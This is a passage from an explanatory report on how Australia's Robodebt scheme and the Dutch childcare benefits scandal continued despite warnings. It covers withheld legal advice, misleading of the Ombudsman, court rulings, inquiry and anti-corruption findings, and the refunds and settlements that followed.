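A few people asked whether averaging was legal. On 6 January 2017 the acting head of DHS requested legal advice on it, which the department had never obtained. Its lawyers could produce only weak arguments that it was lawful. Holmes found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she feared that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023)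 reports that Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel of DHS, said he had also raised concerns in 2017.

The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's use of lawyers, also asked in January whether DHS should report averaging as a significant legal issue. It dropped the matter after a conversation with Annette Musolino, DHS's chief counsel, which neither side recorded. The office had no power to force an answer, and it did not ask DSS, which still had the 2014 advice.

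### What the Ombudsman learned in 2017

Richard Glenn's investigation in early 2017 was probably the best chance to end the scheme early. As acting Ombudsman, he could publish his conclusions, refer a legal question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and compel departments to produce documents.

Wilson, Halbert and another DSS official met his staff on 16 January. All three knew about the 2014 advice, but none mentioned it. Two days later DSS asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers responsible for that advice, for a new opinion. She now wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Holmes found that the opinion was wrong and that Pulford had written it under pressure.

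On 19 February Louise Macleod, a senior member of Glenn's staff, asked DSS for any legal advice it had on averaging. A DSS official drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but the department sent only the new one. Holmes concluded that Wilson had decided to leave out the other.

DHS had meanwhile given the investigators the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change. Macleod asked DSS about this, and on 1 March it sent her a document combining the two opinions. DSS falsely claimed that DHS had adjusted the process in response to its concerns, so the law no longer needed to change. DSS also withheld the instructions it had given its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the older opinion was about the same method.

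The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) similarly found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, both by omitting the advice from the first reply and through what DSS told his office about it.

The Ombudsman's office therefore had the 2014 opinion before it published its report, but the opinion came with a false explanation. This makes it harder to know what full disclosure would have achieved. At the Royal Commission, Macleod saw 2014 emails that were new to her. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), she said the Ombudsman would have publicly called for the scheme to be scrapped if DSS had supplied the advice at the time. She may have been too optimistic. The Canberra Times reported that her team already had concerns about averaging, and that she had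 been unable to persuade Glenn to include them in the final report.

An earlier draft had raised questions about legality. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubts at the time and should have referred the department to the tribunal, according to The New Daily (2023). Holmes criticised Glenn's office for not getting its own legal advice and for not using its compulsory powers when the departments' answers were plainly incomplete. DHS officials treated the report's content as negotiable, and nobody in Glenn's office corrected them.

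Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, signed a letter saying that the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements, without checking whether this was true. The Ombudsman printed the letter as an appendix, and both departments then quoted the published report to defend the scheme. Holmes found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times). When Michael Keenan replaced Tudge that December, his department's briefing attributed conclusions to the Ombudsman that were not in the report.

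In 2019, Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at DHS, objected to a section on the scheme's legality that Michael Manthorpe, by then Ombudsman, had drafted for his follow-up report. She said it could influence a court case and told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". He took the section out. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised Leon that a recipient challenging averaging had good prospects in court. She did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, although his report was not yet public.

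### The report that PwC never delivered

In January 2017 Campbell asked the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for help with operating the scheme. By early June PwC had nearly finished a critical report. DHS paid the rest of the fee but never took delivery of the report. Holmes inferred that Campbell had stopped it because it would damage the department's reputation and her own.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded records of any such instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one. Holmes's conclusion therefore rests on inference, although the lack of a record does not prove that Campbell gave no instruction, since officials kept few records of other important decisions about the scheme. Even a finished report might only have led to more improvements to letters and screens, because PwC was there to fix operational problems.

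### Losing quietly at the tribunal

After Terry Carney set aside an averaged debt in March 2017, a DHS lawyer reviewed his decision and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. DHS let the decision stand but did not apply his reasoning to anyone else.

DHS could keep using the calculation for years after tribunal members had rejected it because the tribunal did not publish its first-level social security decisions. DHS did not tell other members about the rulings against it, or that it had chosen not to appeal them, so a member hearing a new case might never learn of them. Accepting a loss meant giving up one debt, while an appeal could have put the whole method at risk. In 2018 DSS abandoned an appeal against another decision after an internal memo pointed out that the case would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the online system.

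DHS said it had not appealed because it wanted to spare the recipients the process. Holmes was sceptical. Even if that was part of the reason, the department could have spared those recipients and still asked its lawyers whether the decisions applied to everyone else.

The barrister Peter Hanks made the legal case against the scheme publicly at an administrative law conference on 20 July 2017. A DHS lawyer emailed summaries to Musolino while Hanks was still speaking, and she sent one to Campbell at 8:41 that evening. The department did not seek outside advice. DHS knew about the argument within hours, so it is difficult to blame the lack of a response on poor communication.

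### The 2018 advice left in draft

Leon had not worked on the scheme before she came to DHS. On 1 March 2018, after hearing about another of Carney's decisions, she asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that DHS had based its decision on the information it had. Leon said she later asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was.

Holmes found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for this confidence and had failed to give proper advice in 2017 because her superiors did not want it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that Musolino had engaged in corrupt conduct.

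At DSS, Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. She asked for permission to get external advice and was refused. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, approved the request. On 14 August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that did not support DHS's use of averaging.

In September Essex agreed that somebody should brief the minister, but nobody did. Lumley gave her a folder containing all the legal advice on the scheme, with a chronology, and raised the matter again in December. DSS paid the firm's invoice but never asked it to finalise the draft.

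DSS's lawyers had followed their usual practice of letting the officials who requested advice decide what to do with it. Holmes thought Essex might have hesitated because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, who had become head of DSS in September 2017. Two other senior officials said they had not been told about the advice, and Holmes believed them.

### The Solicitor-General's opinion

Court cases eventually forced the government to get an answer on averaging that it could not ignore. Madeleine Masterton, a former welfare recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. DHS recalculated the debt five days later as part of an attempt to avoid a ruling on averaging.

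On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, advised in a draft that she had good prospects of success. It recommended getting an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. DHS took five months to prepare the request. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not support a debt.

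Leon did not tell Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, until 29 October, and DSS received the opinion on 7 November. Holmes criticised the delay but did not think Leon had acted in bad faith. Robert ordered a stop on 8 November and announced it on 19 November. Over the scheme's last three financial years, DHS had used averaging in between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts it calculated, so each month of delay added more debts based on averaging.

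The Solicitor-General's reasoning was close to what Mason had written in 2014. But the government now had to respond to Deanna Amato's court case, so officials could no longer leave the question in a draft or settle it by reassuring one another. On 11 October a barrister had advised that the government had no properly arguable defence in the case.

### The findings of 2026

The table compares the allegations in the Royal Commission's six referrals, which it made in a sealed chapter of its report, with the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings.

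| Person | Position | What the Royal Commission alleged | Finding in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, DHS | Knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and helped to write it | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert | Group manager, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
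| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, DHS | Withheld proper legal advice in 2017 and overstated DHS's case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | Helped to mislead cabinet, and stopped the 2017 legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

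The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Witnesses had to answer its questions, and their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. Without those admissions, the Commission did not think there was enough evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It made its own findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard, though it required stronger evidence for serious allegations.

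The agency decided in April 2024 to take no action on the referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner ran the investigation that followed. The findings came more than two and a half years after the referrals.

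The result can also be criticised. The investigation heard 39 witnesses over 35 days, all in private, so the public could not watch officials explain themselves as it had at the Royal Commission. It covered only the six people and a few episodes, which left out most of the ministers who later defended the scheme. It made no recommendations, on the grounds that the government had already carried out the relevant ones from 2023.

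Its summary of events also includes the questionable claim that the Ombudsman had "determined" in 2017 that the OCI complied with the law. That assurance came from Pratt's letter, and Glenn's office had removed its own discussion of legality. The latest official account of the scheme therefore contains the misunderstanding that helped to keep it going.

### How far a minister may rely on a department

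Holmes and the later investigation differ most over Morrison. Holmes concluded that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful (The New Daily, 2023). In February 2015 he had signed a brief saying that the measure needed legislation, but less than five weeks later he took a proposal to cabinet indicating that it did not. In her view, he should have asked what had changed.

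Morrison rejected Holmes's findings. The case for him is that ministers cannot redo their departments' legal work, and that two departments had let him take forward a document saying no legislation was needed. Holmes accepted part of this, finding that officials had failed to give him frank and full advice and that he could read the checklist as reflecting DSS's view. According to Canberra Daily, the National Anti-Corruption Commission went further and said he had failed to realise the advice was misleading because of the departments' shortcomings.

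These conclusions can be reconciled because the two inquiries applied different tests. Corrupt conduct broadly means undermining the honest or impartial work of public officials, or breaching public trust. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question through haste or lack of interest without doing either. The 2026 finding removes the suggestion that Morrison was dishonest, but he still had a clear reason to ask why the legislation was no longer needed.

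Holmes was more lenient with Payne, who she said was entitled to rely on the assurance in the cabinet proposal. That is a little surprising, since the January brief to Payne had described averaging more openly than the brief Morrison signed. But Holmes could point out that Morrison, not Payne, took the measure to cabinet and was responsible for DSS, the department whose legal advice had apparently changed.

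Ministers had less excuse for relying on officials after January 2017, when the criticism was public. Holmes found that Christian Porter, then Minister for Social Services, should have asked for any legal advice his department had, and that Keenan should have satisfied himself that DHS was acting lawfully. DHS had told Keenan that the legal basis was sound. Robert said cabinet solidarity required him to defend the scheme in public. Holmes replied that it did not require him to quote debt accuracy figures he knew could not be right.

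### Blunder or conspiracy

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Two years later, the *Government Response* to the Royal Commission stated that Robodebt "was not an innocent mistake". A Labor government was judging its opponents' policy, but it had far more evidence than Murphy, who was approving a settlement without a trial.

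The 2026 investigation found that two senior officials intentionally misled people who might have stopped the scheme, which weakens the case that it was a simple blunder. The findings do not support a single conspiracy either. Withnell of DHS misled DSS, and Wilson of DSS misled the Ombudsman two years later. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the head of DHS, its chief lawyer or the minister.

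Ignorance of the law explains how the scheme began better than it explains why it continued. Ryman and Britton, who developed the proposal, were not lawyers and sincerely believed that averaging was allowed. But from January 2015 senior DHS officials knew that DSS's lawyers disagreed, and by early 2017 DHS's own lawyers were struggling to defend the method.

The expected savings explain why so few people wanted a clear answer about averaging. Governments budgeted for $4.77 billion in savings from the scheme up to 2021–22, which made the budget look closer to balance long before any money was collected. An official who questioned averaging was also putting those savings at risk. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back.

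After 2016, treating complaints as service problems helped keep warnings from stopping the scheme, much as deception had earlier. Tudge's staff and DHS could sincerely work on clearer letters and a better website. Each improvement also gave ministers something to announce when the next complaint came in, while the software and the officers went on averaging incomes.

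## Why warnings did not stop the Dutch recoveries

DHS avoided a court ruling on income averaging because it expected to lose. The Dutch Benefits office went to court to have the all-or-nothing rule confirmed, and it kept winning until October 2019. Dutch ministers and officials who disliked the rule argued mainly that it was harmful, because the country's highest administrative court had accepted it as lawful.

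### What ministers heard before 2015

Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister during the Bulgarian fraud, had doubts about the rule before that affair began. *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the original Dutch version of the first parliamentary inquiry's report, reconstructs what Weekers and other ministers knew.

Late in 2012, officials advised Weekers against reclaiming every year of benefit from clients of the childcare business Appelbloesem, because of the harm to parents and the risk of bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be more lenient still and make the parents pay only their own share of the bill. On 19 December, the Council of State upheld full recovery. Officials then told Weekers that the law allowed no other option, and he gave in.

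Lodewijk Asscher, the Minister of Social Affairs, was responsible for childcare policy. A note in early 2013 mentioned the large repayments in the Appelbloesem case, but he did not ask about them. That August, his officials told him that full recovery seemed a very severe penalty for parents who had responded to advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing it was against the rules. He received several letters from or on behalf of affected parents in December 2013 and June 2014.

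Eric Wiebes succeeded Weekers in early 2014. When a similar case, De Parel, came up late that year, tax officials told him that the rule could cause parents serious financial trouble, and they proposed collecting only the unpaid share. Wiebes agreed and offered to speak to Asscher if the two ministries could not settle it. In 2015 it became clear that Asscher's officials did not want a change, but Wiebes forgot his offer and nobody reminded him.

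Each ministry could say the other was responsible for fixing the problem. The finance ministry thought that only a change in the law would help, and Social Affairs was responsible for childcare policy. But when MPs asked in September 2014 what could be done for parents with large debts, Asscher referred them to the junior finance minister. His ministry was working on a plan to pay childcare providers directly instead of through parents. It spent years on this plan before the government dropped it in April 2018, and in the meantime did nothing for parents who were already in debt.

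### How the Council of State came to uphold the rule

Parents who lost an objection could go to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State). *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) is the review by the division's judges of their own role. The division received no childcare benefit cases before 2008, 24 from 2008 to 2010, 128 in 2011 and 209 in 2012. By the end of 2020 it had ruled in 1,591 cases, about 1,000 of which concerned benefits that the office had set to zero.

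The first of these rulings, in 2011 and 2012, concerned parents who could prove no payments or almost none. One family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. The judges accepted the office's view that parents who could not prove the full cost had no right to any benefit. A rule that granted benefits in proportion to proven costs would also have left these parents with little or nothing, so the judges adopted the strict rule in cases where it made little difference.

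In 2004 the Council's advisory division, which comments on bills, urged the government to include a hardship clause. The government refused because the Benefits office would have to work like a machine, and exceptions would slow it down. The Council's judicial division later took the missing clause as a sign that lawmakers had deliberately ruled out exceptions, and this was one of its reasons for reading the law strictly.

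From late 2012, more of the parents who appealed could prove some of their costs, and by 2015 the amount they could not prove was often small. Dutch administrative judges can normally overturn a decision if its harm is out of proportion to its purpose. But this test applies only where the law gives officials a choice, and the judges had already ruled that the childcare benefit law gave them none. In their review, the judges called this a legal "trap" they had made themselves.

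In court, the Benefits office argued that parents would have no reason to pay their own share if the office reclaimed only that share when it caught them. But if a family receives €12,000 in benefit, owes €3,000 itself and has a one in ten chance of being caught (an invented figure), not paying saves it €3,000, and it repays an average of €300 under the milder rule. The all-or-nothing rule, which reclaims the full €12,000, raises that average only to €1,200, so a family that thought only about money would still cheat. The office could also fine parents who had deliberately broken the rules, without ruining those who had lost a receipt.

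### Why each ruling made the next challenge harder

Judges at the Rotterdam district court applied a proportional rule. They also wrote to the Council of State about it, and judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council's judges then discussed it among themselves but did not change their position. They never answered the letter, and their rulings did not address the Rotterdam court's arguments.

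When many judges independently read a law the same way, their agreement is a good reason to trust the reading, but rulings that simply follow an earlier one add no new reasoning. The Council of State partly built its rulings from standard blocks of text, and some of its judges and lawyers found it hard to raise their unease about the results. Colleagues stressed that similar cases should end the same way, which is normally a good principle but also preserves old mistakes.

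The court's rulings gave others a reason to stop questioning the recoveries. The Benefits office took the rulings as permission to continue, and Weekers's officials told him he had no choice. A 2021 lecture published by the Nationaal Archief alleged that district judges knew the Council would overturn decisions in parents' favour. Parliament could have changed the law, but in 2014 MPs voted down a motion to investigate the harshness of the recoveries and relax the approach. The judges later said they had been influenced by the political mood, which was focused on preventing abuse.

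The Council's judges did soften the rule slightly. In June 2016 they limited recovery to the previous five years and told the office to ignore rounding differences. From 2015 they also steered the parties to settlements in about 100 cases, about a tenth of the cases in which benefits had been set to zero. The Council did not register these settlements or tell the district courts about them. The settlements helped individual families but probably delayed a change in the rule, as the judges later acknowledged.

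The judges knew little about what happened to families afterwards, because disputes about debt collection went to the civil courts. When the judges asked, the office's representatives always answered that parents could get an affordable repayment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. This made the consequences sound manageable, but the representatives did not explain how often officials refused a plan under that exception.

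### Sandra Palmen's memo

On 8 March 2017 the Council ruled in favour of a parent from the CAF 11 investigation. It held that the Benefits office had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspension when it stopped the parent's payments. Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal advice at the office, wrote a memo about the ruling two days later.

Palmen criticised officials for stopping benefits for about 300 people on the wrong legal basis, without due care, proper reasons or legal protection, and for leaving objections unanswered for two years. She thought the decision to keep fighting in the higher court had been very risky. She advised the office to accept the complaints and offer the parents compensation.

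The office's management team discussed the memo that month and decided to examine parents individually before offering them anything. Nobody told Wiebes about it. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, Palmen also lacked the independence that legal advisers had elsewhere in the tax administration.

The memo then stayed out of sight for more than three years. In 2019 the finance ministry left it out of factsheets it prepared for the junior minister. Government auditors investigating similar cases apparently never received it either, according to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021). In October 2020 the government gave parliament a version with the most important passages blacked out. It cited its practice of withholding officials' personal views on policy, known as the "Rutte doctrine" after Prime Minister Mark Rutte. It released the full text only after the inquiry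 read the missing advice aloud at a public hearing.

The consultants found no proof that anyone had deliberately withheld the memo. Some emails seemed to imply that staff had knowingly not archived it, but those staff gave a different explanation, according to government answers published by the Tweede Kamer.

The inquiry did not get the memo earlier because it had asked only for documents addressed to the deputy director-general or anyone more senior. The memo had gone to managers below that level, as the government explained to the Tweede Kamer.

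### The Ombudsman's report of August 2017

The National Ombudsman's investigation began with a lawyer's complaint in February 2016 about the slow handling of seven objections she had filed for three clients. She also pointed out that all the families using the same agency had lost their benefit. The Ombudsman's report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), gives the number of families as 232. This figure came from the agency, and the Benefits office could neither confirm nor deny it.

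The lawyer had seen seven inspection reports on individual childminders that listed no shortcomings. The agency's director did not see the results of a May 2014 inspection until December 2016, when disputing them could no longer make a difference. When parents had supplied the papers requested but the office wanted more, it never gave them a chance to send the rest. It decided 41 per cent of the objections late, by an average of 18 months.

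The investigators called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended apologies and compensation. A year earlier the Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, had found a similarly excessive reaction at the same office, which had made 3,745 families wait three to six months for another benefit. He called the resemblance worrying.

The report concerned only one agency's clients and criticised how the office stopped payments and handled objections. It described the requirement to prove every payment but did not challenge it. Officials could therefore admit mistakes in CAF 11 without changing the all-or-nothing rule.

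The government made even that admission grudgingly. On 8 September officials briefed Wiebes on the legal consequences of apologising (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). Answering questions from the MP Pieter Omtzigt, the government defended the old approach, saying it had fitted "the political and social context" of 2013 and 2014 (Tweede Kamer, 2017). That month it also told parliament there was no sign that the abrupt stop had caused parents unnecessary damage, an answer Wiebes called "idiotic" under oath three years later.

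Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes in October 2017, agreed to apologise only to parents whose benefit the office had wrongly stopped. Those who wanted money had to ask for it individually. Snel (2017) sent the tax administration's formal reply to parliament in November. The report led to no internal investigation of CAF 11, as a later letter to the Tweede Kamer confirmed. Officials assured Snel that the problems were in the past, and he did not ask whether other families had been through the same thing.

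### Journalists, MPs and the summer of 2019

Omtzigt kept questioning ministers after his party, the Christian Democrats, joined the government in October 2017, even though he was now supposed to support them. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, he raised the office's failure to tell parents which documents were missing. Renske Leijten, an opposition MP, was freer to criticise. In August 2019 her Socialist Party presented a dossier of complaints, and the resulting press coverage drew attention to the label of intent or gross negligence.

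Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the basis for CAF 11. On 4 June 2019 Snel learned that this basis was inadequate and that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters from the start. For the first time he was willing to offer real compensation.

The parents still had to wait, because Snel decided against a quick gesture that officials had considered. He left compensation to the committee under Piet Hein Donner, which the government had set up in May. Paying the CAF 11 families would not have cost much, but ministers worried about legal risks and about what other parents might then claim. They also hoped that advice from a respected outsider would settle the argument in parliament. Donner had headed the Council of State from 2012 to 2018, though not its judicial division.

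That summer Snel also learned that officials were still forcing parents in the other CAF cases to pay, for example by seizing their property. He agreed not to pause these collections, but changed his mind in early November after parliament pressed him. The committee published its finding of institutional bias on 14 November, which finally allowed compensation in CAF 11.

### The rulings of 23 October 2019

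Snel and Tamara van Ark, the junior minister for Social Affairs, decided on 9 October 2019 to prepare a proportional rule. Two weeks later the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings. The first required the Benefits office to weigh the consequences for parents when it determined how much benefit they were due, and the second when it decided how much to reclaim.

In one of the cases, the parents had received €15,937 for each of 2014 and 2015. They could not account for €2,174.30 of the 2014 money and €8,016 of the 2015 money. Under the old rule, they would have had to repay everything for both years. The judges later calculated that a proportional rule would have left them €7,921 for 2015, and the same method gives nearly €13,763 for 2014. Parents with large gaps in their records would still have had to repay a lot under a proportional rule.

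The judges achieved this by reading the existing law differently, as Parliament had not changed it. That is good but not conclusive evidence that the law had never required the harsh result, since judges sometimes stretch a law's wording to avoid an injustice. According to the Raad van State review, most of the legal scholars who have since commented on the case think the old reading was wrong. More of them accept the strict reading of article 26, on recovery, than the strict reading of the rules on entitlement. Almost none of them had objected before October 2019.

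Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the judicial division, at first called it "decidedly unusual" for a parliamentary committee to judge the work of the highest administrative court. Ten months later, after reviewing their own work, the judges conceded that the criticism was right. They apologised for failing to give parents the protection they were entitled to, and admitted that they could and should have changed the rule earlier. Van Ettekoven also led the review, but a committee of outsiders supervised it and the judges interviewed parents and their lawyers. The judges still found no single explanation for why they had not changed the rule until 2019.

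### The resignation and the two inquiries

The first inquiry questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. It concluded that the Benefits office, lawmakers and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Parliament and the cabinet had passed a very harsh law, the office had handled families' cases in bulk, and judges had helped to sustain a practice that the law did not require. The inquiry also criticised the government for giving parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information.

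Its verdict on ministers was more measured. Weekers, Wiebes, Asscher and Rutte had helped to start the tough approach to fraud, but Weekers and Wiebes did not know how the Benefits office carried it out. Both complained of a "layer of clay" in the tax administration that kept information from moving up. This is only a partial excuse, because both did learn of the harm done by the all-or-nothing rule and neither changed it.

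On 15 January 2021 the cabinet sent parliament its response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and resigned. Rutte apologised to the parents and their children and promised reforms. The political consequences were modest, since an election was already due in March and Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet.

The second inquiry, which reported in 2024, looked at fraud policy and public services more widely. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), criticised all three branches of the state and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. This warning is less well supported than the findings about the past, because the committee did no in-depth research on the years after its study period, as it acknowledged in answers to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer.

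Parliament also asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, for an outside view. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) treated the lack of discretion in the law as a possible root cause, which the office had made worse by choosing the strictest interpretation. It blamed weak scrutiny partly on coalition politics. Dutch governments often have narrow majorities, so parties strongly discourage their own MPs from criticising ministers. Before 2019, only a few MPs had acted.

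The opinion is based largely on a translation of the first inquiry's report, so it does not independently confirm the facts. It is more useful for its comparisons, such as the one with Norway, where the welfare agency wrongly penalised people for taking certain benefits abroad and some went to prison. Norwegian courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on the agency's own reading of the law.

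In the Council of Europe press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the Commission called the failings "serious and systemic" but added that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. The Benefits office adopted its strict reading in 2009, and it took ten years and the efforts of persistent lawyers, two newsrooms and a handful of MPs to get ministers to act.

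### What ministers knew about the harm and the software

Ministers learned about different parts of the affair years apart, often long after officials did.

| Fact | When officials knew | When ministers learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| A small defect could cost parents a year's benefit | From 2009, when the Benefits office chose the rule | Weekers in 2012; Wiebes and Asscher by late 2014 |
| Officials stopped payments to whole groups without individual checks | By 2014, when they did so in CAF 11 | Wiebes in August 2017; Snel after taking office that October |
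| Officials had treated the CAF 11 parents as suspects without good grounds | An internal evaluation had found serious faults by early 2016 | Snel on 4 June 2019 |
| Officials often alleged intent or gross negligence without a second check | By 2016, when they proposed using the label by default | Snel in October and November 2019 |
| The risk classification model used citizenship | From 2013, when staff built it | By July 2020 at the latest, when the data protection authority published its findings |

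The event in the fourth row could have happened earlier. In February 2018 officials told Snel that the label could keep people at subsistence level for many years. The Benefits office then began telling parents they could ask it to stop deducting old debts from their current childcare benefit, but nobody looked into how officials decided who deserved the label.

Ministers may well not have known how the model worked, since even the caseworkers did not see its scores. That could help explain why the use of citizenship lasted so long, but it does not explain the recoveries. Asscher's officials did not need to understand the software to tell him in August 2013 that full repayment was too severe. Palmen could set out what was wrong with CAF 11 without mentioning a risk score, because officials had chosen those families by their childminding agency.

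The first inquiry's remit also excluded blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles, and its report described the model only briefly. The cabinet resigned over what officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges had done to parents, and they could have discovered most of it by reading the parents' letters.

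## How the debts were reversed and which rules changed

The Australian government could cancel in bulk the debts that relied on averages because it could identify them from its own records. The Dutch government had no list of the parents its Benefits office had treated unfairly, so officials had to identify them one at a time. In late 2026 they were still calculating what many of those parents had lost.

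### How many people Robodebt affected

The Australian government withdrew about A$1.763 billion in debts calculated by averaging income, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected, about 43% of what it had demanded.

Published counts of the people affected range from 381,000 to 648,000, mostly because they measure different things:

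- The government took money from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. That is an average of about $1,970 each.
- It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. This includes people who had not paid anything.
- The class action had about 648,000 members. They included people whose debts did not rely on averaging at all, because they had sent in their own income details after getting a Robodebt letter.

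Two other figures are harder to interpret. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* put the number of people affected at about 450,000. In 2023, the prime minister's office had put it at more than 500,000 (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The best estimate for people with an averaged debt is probably between 400,000 and 450,000.

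The number of reviews was much higher, at about 1.15 million under the three online versions of the scheme, based on figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission. Some people had several reviews, and many reviews found no debt. DHS started about four fifths of the reviews under the two later versions, after newspapers had begun reporting false debts.

### Three rounds of repayment

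| Step | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds announced in 2020 | About $751 million | Returning what people had paid |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | $112 million, including legal costs | Interest on that money |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | $475 million, plus up to $73.5 million in costs | Compensation for harm |

The refunds were the simplest step because the Australian government did not have to find out who had reported their earnings honestly. Averaged income could not support a debt in either case, so some people who had under-reported their earnings presumably got their money back too.

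The $1.2 billion that news reports often give as the value of the first settlement includes refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was the $112 million, which the lawyers divided according to how much each person had paid and how long the government had kept it. For example, at an assumed simple interest rate of 4 per cent, someone who had been without $2,000 for two years would get $160. Small payments were therefore to be expected, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reported that 54 per cent of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

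Almost a third of the class action's members had no right to any money. Justice Bernard Murphy said this "troubled" him, and he let 680 objectors leave the class action late so they could keep their right to sue. He still approved the settlement, partly because he thought the negligence claim was weak. The claimants would have had to show that the government owed them a duty of care, and it was uncertain whether a court would award damages for distress.

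The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement, arguing that it no longer looked fair. The government settled with them before the court decided the appeal, without admitting liability. Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the payment would be the largest from a class action in Australian history.

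Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. According to Garbutt-Young, Beach criticised officials for being "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. About 125,000 people had registered to claim, fewer than a third of the roughly 450,000 affected.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* explains how the money was to be divided. The claimants' lawyers planned to ask for $71.25 million of the $475 million to go to the company that funded the case, and $200,000 to the people who had led it. That would leave $403.55 million, or about $3,200 per registered claimant. People can choose between two kinds of payment:

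- A fixed payment, for which the notice proposed $750 to $1,750 for most people who had paid an averaged debt. People who had not paid one could get $350 to $1,000 if they could prove some other loss.
- An individual assessment, with up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to $50,000 for personal injury. An injury claim needs support from a medical practitioner.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, but the first individually assessed payments are not due until mid-2028. Someone whose debt dates from 2016 would wait twelve years for one of these.

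### What the scheme cost the government

Holmes put Robodebt's net cost at about $565 million, which is the $971 million the government spent on running the scheme and winding it back, minus the estimated savings. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services, read out these figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million, less than a tenth of the forecast $4.77 billion.

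Holmes reported before the second settlement. Adding its maximum of $548.5 million would bring the net cost to about $1.1 billion.

Garbutt-Young gave a much higher figure of more than $2.4 billion. This matches the total of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that recipients never paid. Without that, the refunds and settlements cost the government about $1.4 billion, and more than half of this was money it had taken from recipients.

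### Deaths linked to Robodebt

The Royal Commission recorded at least two suicides in which the families named the scheme as a factor. At the 2026 hearing, Beach thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Neither statement is a finding that a debt caused a death, and they cannot be used to estimate how many people died because of the scheme.

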